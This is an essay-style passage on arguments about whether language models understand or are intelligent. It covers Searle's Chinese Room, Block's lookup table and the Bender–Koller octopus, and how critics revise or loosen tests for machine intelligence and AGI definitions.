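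Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a large stock of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without knowing that they are answers. He understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program does only what he does, so Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

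The most common reply is that the man is only part of a system that includes the rules and stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Douglas Hofstadter, Ray Kurzweil and Jack Copeland have made this reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system but still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" meant.

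The philosopher David Cole gave a better version of the reply. If people outside asked the room what it had for breakfast or what it thought of Mao, the answers would not reflect Searle's memories or beliefs, and he would not know what they said. So if following the rules creates a mind that understands Chinese, that mind is not Searle's, and his failure to understand Chinese is no evidence that it doesn't exist. Cole's reply exposes a gap in Searle's argument, but it gives no reason to think that following the rules does create a mind.

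A year after Searle's paper, the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* described a machine that stores its answers in advance. It expanded on the table that Shannon and McCarthy had imagined in 1956. A team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and types the next line. It would pass any one-hour test, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking.

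Nobody could build this machine. Block considered a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, which would allow 10¹⁵⁰⁰ different conversations of 100 sentences. He replied that it did not matter whether the machine could be built, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, challenged the toaster comparison. He imagines that psychologists one day write a program that models a human mind, and people agree that it is intelligent. Software could then convert that program into a table, with no programmers inventing the replies. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the program with mental states should also credit the table with them. He thinks people find the table stupid because they look at the simple search and ignore what the table contains.

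McDermott's reply assumes that a program stays intelligent through any conversion that leaves its answers the same, which Block would deny. But the reply still weakens Block's explanation that the programmers did all the thinking, because in McDermott's version no programmer thought of the answers.

Block's conclusion is narrower than Searle's, and he was one of the first to press the systems reply against Searle. He thinks some ways of producing answers rule out intelligence, but he would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. Someone can therefore accept Block's argument and still call a language model intelligent, depending on how it produces its answers.

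The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the third argument in July 2020. It appeared after GPT-2 and a few weeks after the description of GPT-3, whereas the other two arguments predate both models. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting what each will say, though it has never seen any of the things they write about. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander faces an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to say.

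Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate with them. They argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn this relation because its training data contains the words but not the intentions.

The best reply is that the octopus had too little text to learn from. It overheard two people, while GPT-3 learned from a large part of the web, which contains plenty of advice about bears. A model can repeat or adapt that advice without having seen a bear, so it would not necessarily fail in the emergency. Bender and Koller could still say that the model didn't know what its advice meant, but they would need different evidence.

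Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* also replies to Searle. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings have similar lists. If animals were scored from 0 to 10 for danger and speed, a tiger might be (10, 10) and a rattlesnake (8, 3). With thousands of such scores, the list captures much of what people know about tigers, and Nonzero considers this a kind of meaning. Newer models also accept images, so a user can point a phone at an apple and get its correct name.

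The image argument works better against Bender and Koller than against Searle. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its training also connected words to things outside the text. Searle considered a robot with a television camera in 1980 and thought the camera would add no understanding, because its signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols he couldn't read.

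Nonzero also suggests that Searle changed his argument. In 2010 he described it as being about consciousness as well as meaning, and Nonzero says his 1980 paper never mentions consciousness. The paper does mention it, at least in the late draft that circulated for comment, where Searle allows that some other chemistry might produce "consciousness, intentionality, and all the rest of it". He did not make consciousness a condition of understanding in that draft, so his emphasis may have shifted. But he had already rejected the camera in 1980, and no machine had met his original condition by 2010.

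Many philosophers find it hard to hold to these arguments when they imagine a real machine. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) tried to reconcile the view that Turing's test is hopeless as a sufficient condition for intelligence with the view that only "our orneriness" would make us deny intelligence to a machine that passed it in full. He thought both were well founded. Someone who is drawn to both views will probably sound inconsistent when a machine passes, even if their considered opinion has not changed.

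### Good reasons for dropping a test

The fourth premise is false when someone discovers another way to pass. In an example from the philosopher James Moor, a machine passes the Turing test, and then it turns out that a hidden person was operating it by remote control. Nobody would say that withdrawing the verdict was moving the goalposts.

Block used a chess story to make the same point. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so they are really playing each other. Spectators think he is a genius until they learn his method. They then change their minds about him without changing what they mean by "genius", since everyone already knew that a performance could be misleading.

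Machine learning has many less obvious examples. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell describes a neural network from 2018 that identified malignant skin lesions in photographs with high accuracy, partly by detecting rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions. She also reports that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, a strong sign that its training data included the earlier problems.

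Such a discovery can remove almost all of a pass's value as evidence. The critic who started at 10% went up to 68% after a pass because they believed programs without understanding would rarely pass. If the critic then learns that 80% of such programs would pass, the estimate should fall back to about 12%, without any change in what the critic means by understanding.

The critic needs evidence that there is another way to pass. It is reasonable to suspect that the machine memorized the answers, but this can be tested with new questions, as Bryan Caplan did when he gave GPT-4 an exam from a new course. If the machine does equally well on those, the fourth premise is true of a critic who still dismisses the result without another reason.

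In 1980, Searle agreed that if a robot behaved like a person in a wide range of situations, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind, as long as nobody knew anything more about it. He added that he would withdraw that judgment once he learned that a formal program controlled the robot. He would seem to have changed his standard to someone who knew only the two verdicts, but he had said in advance what would make him withdraw the first.

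When people have a good reason to drop a test, the mistake may have been trusting it in the first place, as Hofstadter trusted chess.

### Why explanations make machines look stupid

Letting critics appeal to how a machine works raises a serious difficulty, because once people know how any machine works, they may always feel that they have found a trick.

Turing noticed this in a 1948 report, where he wrote that if we can explain and predict a thing's behavior, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022) argues that he built his test around this observation. On its reading, Turing thought that whether something is intelligent, like whether it is beautiful, depends partly on how people respond to it. This would explain why he wanted ordinary judges, since an engineer who knows exactly how the machine works would be less inclined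 to see it as intelligent.

People can also seem mindless when we look at their inner workings. Block reported an argument by the philosopher William Lycan, who asked readers to imagine shrinking to the size of a molecule and standing inside someone's brain. They would see molecules bouncing around, and it might seem absurd that this was someone's experience. So the feeling that a mechanism is too simple or mindless is unreliable, since we would have it about ourselves. Block accepted that such intuitions are easy to manipulate. He attributed his own verdict on the stored-answers machine to how little processing it did, but admitted that he could not say much about what kind of processing intelligence requires.

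Scott Alexander gives three possible explanations for why people keep withdrawing their tests, in Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*:

- It is unexpectedly easy to imitate intelligence without having it.
- Human egos are so fragile that people will always refuse to call a machine intelligent.
- "Intelligence" is a meaningless concept, because it always consists of processes that do not look intelligent once people understand them.

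Alexander accepts all three explanations to some extent, but suspects that the third is closest to the truth. We can roughly tell them apart by their predictions. If imitation is easy, a machine that passes one test should fail others that would be easy for a person who passed the first. ELIZA fits this well, as does Deep Blue, which could only play chess. If egos are to blame, people should refuse to credit the machine whatever it does. Some may, but Hofstadter and Caplan both conceded points they would have preferred to win.

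The third explanation is the most awkward for critics. If human intelligence also consists of unintelligent parts, finding such parts in a machine does not count against the machine. But Alexander's word "meaningless" goes too far, because the word "shelter" still means something even though no single brick in a house provides it. The explanation supports a weaker conclusion, that critics have to judge what the whole system can do and cannot dismiss it by describing one of its steps.

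An explanation is a good reason to think less of a machine if it helps us predict where the machine will fail. A doctor who knows about the rulers can predict that the network will classify a harmless mole as malignant if someone lays a ruler beside it. The explanation that a model "only predicts the next word" doesn't help us predict its failures in this way. Block's table is a harder case because it would not fail during its hour. People who think it unintelligent must rely on the kind of intuition that Lycan showed to be unreliable, or on the fact that it could not reply after the hour ended.

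Alexander also observes that a single advance tends to look like a mere trick, while many advances together make the critics look unreasonable. This is expected if each pass is weak evidence. Suppose a program that understands is only 1.2 times as likely to pass a given test as one that doesn't. One pass should raise a 10% estimate that the program understands to just under 12%, a change a critic can fairly ignore. Ten independent passes should raise it to about 41%. A critic who dismisses each pass separately and never adds them up makes a mistake, though the passes may not be independent if one shortcut, such as having seen the questions, explains several of them.

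### Telling a good revision from a bad one

gus1365199 borrows a way of judging such changes from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Astronomers who believed that everything circled the Earth kept adding epicycles, smaller circles within a planet's path, to make their theory fit what they saw. The additions accounted for known movements but failed to predict anything new. When later astronomers found that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory required, they also added something to save their theory, an unseen planet. But they calculated where it should be, and Johann Galle pointed his telescope there and found Neptune.

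Both groups changed their account after an awkward observation, so the timing doesn't show whether a change was good. Lakatos called a line of research progressive if its changes lead to new predictions, and degenerating if they only explain away the evidence against it. By this test, a good revision of the standard for machines specifies in advance what a machine must do to meet it. The makers of the ARC-AGI tests did this each time they released a new version.

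Sometimes people had a criterion but never needed to state it. In a graduate seminar that gus1365199 describes, students discussed whether people could be friends with chatbots, given that many already have human friends they know only through text. One student realized that those friendships included an unspoken assumption that they would meet if the friend came to town. The student would be hurt to learn that the friend had visited without getting in touch.

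Anyone can claim afterwards that they always had another condition in mind. One test of that claim is whether they also apply the condition to people. The student's condition passes, since it explains why a human friend's silence would hurt. A critic who says that real writers never need a second draft would fail, because human writers often do.

Two common objections to machine writing are that the model does not understand what it writes and that the writing has no voice. Each objection can mean several things, and only some of those meanings set a condition that a text could meet.

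| Objection | What would satisfy it | Could a text do so? |
|---|---|---|
| It does not understand: it fails when the problem changes slightly | Reliable answers to new and reworded problems | Yes |
| It does not understand: it has learned only from words | Training that connects words to things or intentions | No, but a machine could |
| It does not understand: it only runs a program | A machine with the same causal powers as a brain | No |
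| It has no voice: its prose could be anyone's | A manner that readers can recognize | Yes |
| It has no voice: everything it writes sounds the same | Variety across many texts | Yes, if there are enough of them |
| It has no voice: nobody is speaking | An author who means what the text says | No |

The first kind of objection about understanding is the easiest to test. Mitchell describes an experiment in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is still 190, though a careless solver might subtract the five small ones and get 185. In 2025 every model they tested did substantially worse on such variations. A critic who relies on this result has effectively agreed that a model whose scores stayed the same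 would count against the objection. The best models of late 2026 were mostly consistent across the variants in *Humanity's First Exam*, so the critic should accept that they have come much closer to understanding in this sense.

Searle also said that an artificial brain could think if it duplicated the causes of human thought, and he left open whether other materials would do. But he gave no way of recognizing a machine with the right causal powers from outside, since the man in the room could give any answer that such a machine gave. Nobody can accuse Searle of retreating from this position, but its weakness is that no piece of writing could count against it. A person who holds it shouldn't present a model's mistakes as their main evidence, because they wouldn't change their mind if the mistakes stopped.

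Practiced readers easily recognize ChatGPT's prose, so the complaint that it has no voice is wrong if taken literally. People who make the complaint more often mean that ChatGPT uses the same voice for everything. They could test this by asking it for forty essays on different subjects, each as if by a different person, and checking whether readers could tell them from forty essays by real people. If readers did no better than chance, the critics would have to withdraw the complaint. That result would not have satisfied Geoffrey Jefferson, who cared whether the author felt anything.

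A critic can reasonably hold any of these views, but switching between them is a fault. For example, a critic might call a model's prose generic and, when shown prose that isn't, object that it has no author. If the lack of an author was the real objection, the critic should have said so before asking for better prose.

### The charge that standards fell

Some critics make the opposite complaint, that people have lowered the standard to let machines pass. Searle made a version of it in 1980. Some of his opponents had replied that future engineers would build whatever the brain turned out to need for thought, and that this too would count as artificial intelligence. He answered that the field's original claim, that thinking is computation, was precise, and that redefining the field as anything that produces thought left nothing to test.

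The clearest recent example of a changing standard is the definition of artificial general intelligence. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* cites a 1970 prediction by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". A later test, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a machine to enter a stranger's house and make coffee. Robots continued to struggle with laundry and doorknobs. According to Mitchell, common definitions then narrowed to mental tasks alone, and later to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

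This charge needs the same four premises to be true, and the first is weak here too, because the field never agreed on a definition. In a 2007 book, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin wrote that general intelligence was not a fully well-defined term. People can also narrow a definition for practical reasons, as Marcus and Miles Brundage did when they left cooking out of their bet. It would be a fault to promise a machine that can grease a car and then announce success without one.

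Loosening a definition is harder to defend than narrowing it. OpenAI's charter defines general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, a demanding standard that a machine could clearly fail to meet. But in a 2024 interview, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he no longer thought of general intelligence as a moment in time, and that people would probably not agree even on the year it arrived. He may well be right, but nobody could show that a machine had failed to meet a standard that loose. By Lakatos's test, such a standard is as bad as a critic refusing to say what would be enough.

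In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers took a more careful approach by proposing a scale of levels from "emerging" to "superhuman". ChatGPT qualified as "emerging" general intelligence because it was at least as good as an unskilled person at a wide range of nonphysical tasks. Publishing the higher levels in advance lets people check later claims against them. But the researchers did not specify which tasks to use or how many a system must do, so two people could apply the scale to the same model and disagree about its level.

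Mitchell complains more broadly that AI researchers have reduced intelligence to tasks they can score. She thinks most of them treat having a body, wanting things and acting in the world as irrelevant to intelligence. They also give machines exams, such as the bar exam, that were designed for people who haven't memorized thousands of books. A high score is a fair sign that a lawyer has abilities the exam doesn't test, but it may not be for a machine.

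GPT-3 matched journalists only at producing text that looks like a short news article. A journalist also has to find out what happened, and nobody would accept an invented report from one, however natural it sounded. Anyone who concluded that a machine could do a journalist's job had therefore lowered the standard.

Both complaints can be sincere. According to gus1365199, the policy researcher Helen Toner has argued that "general intelligence" was a more useful term when machines were further from it. Today's best systems exceed some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. People with demanding definitions therefore see the standard falling, while those with easier ones see it rising.
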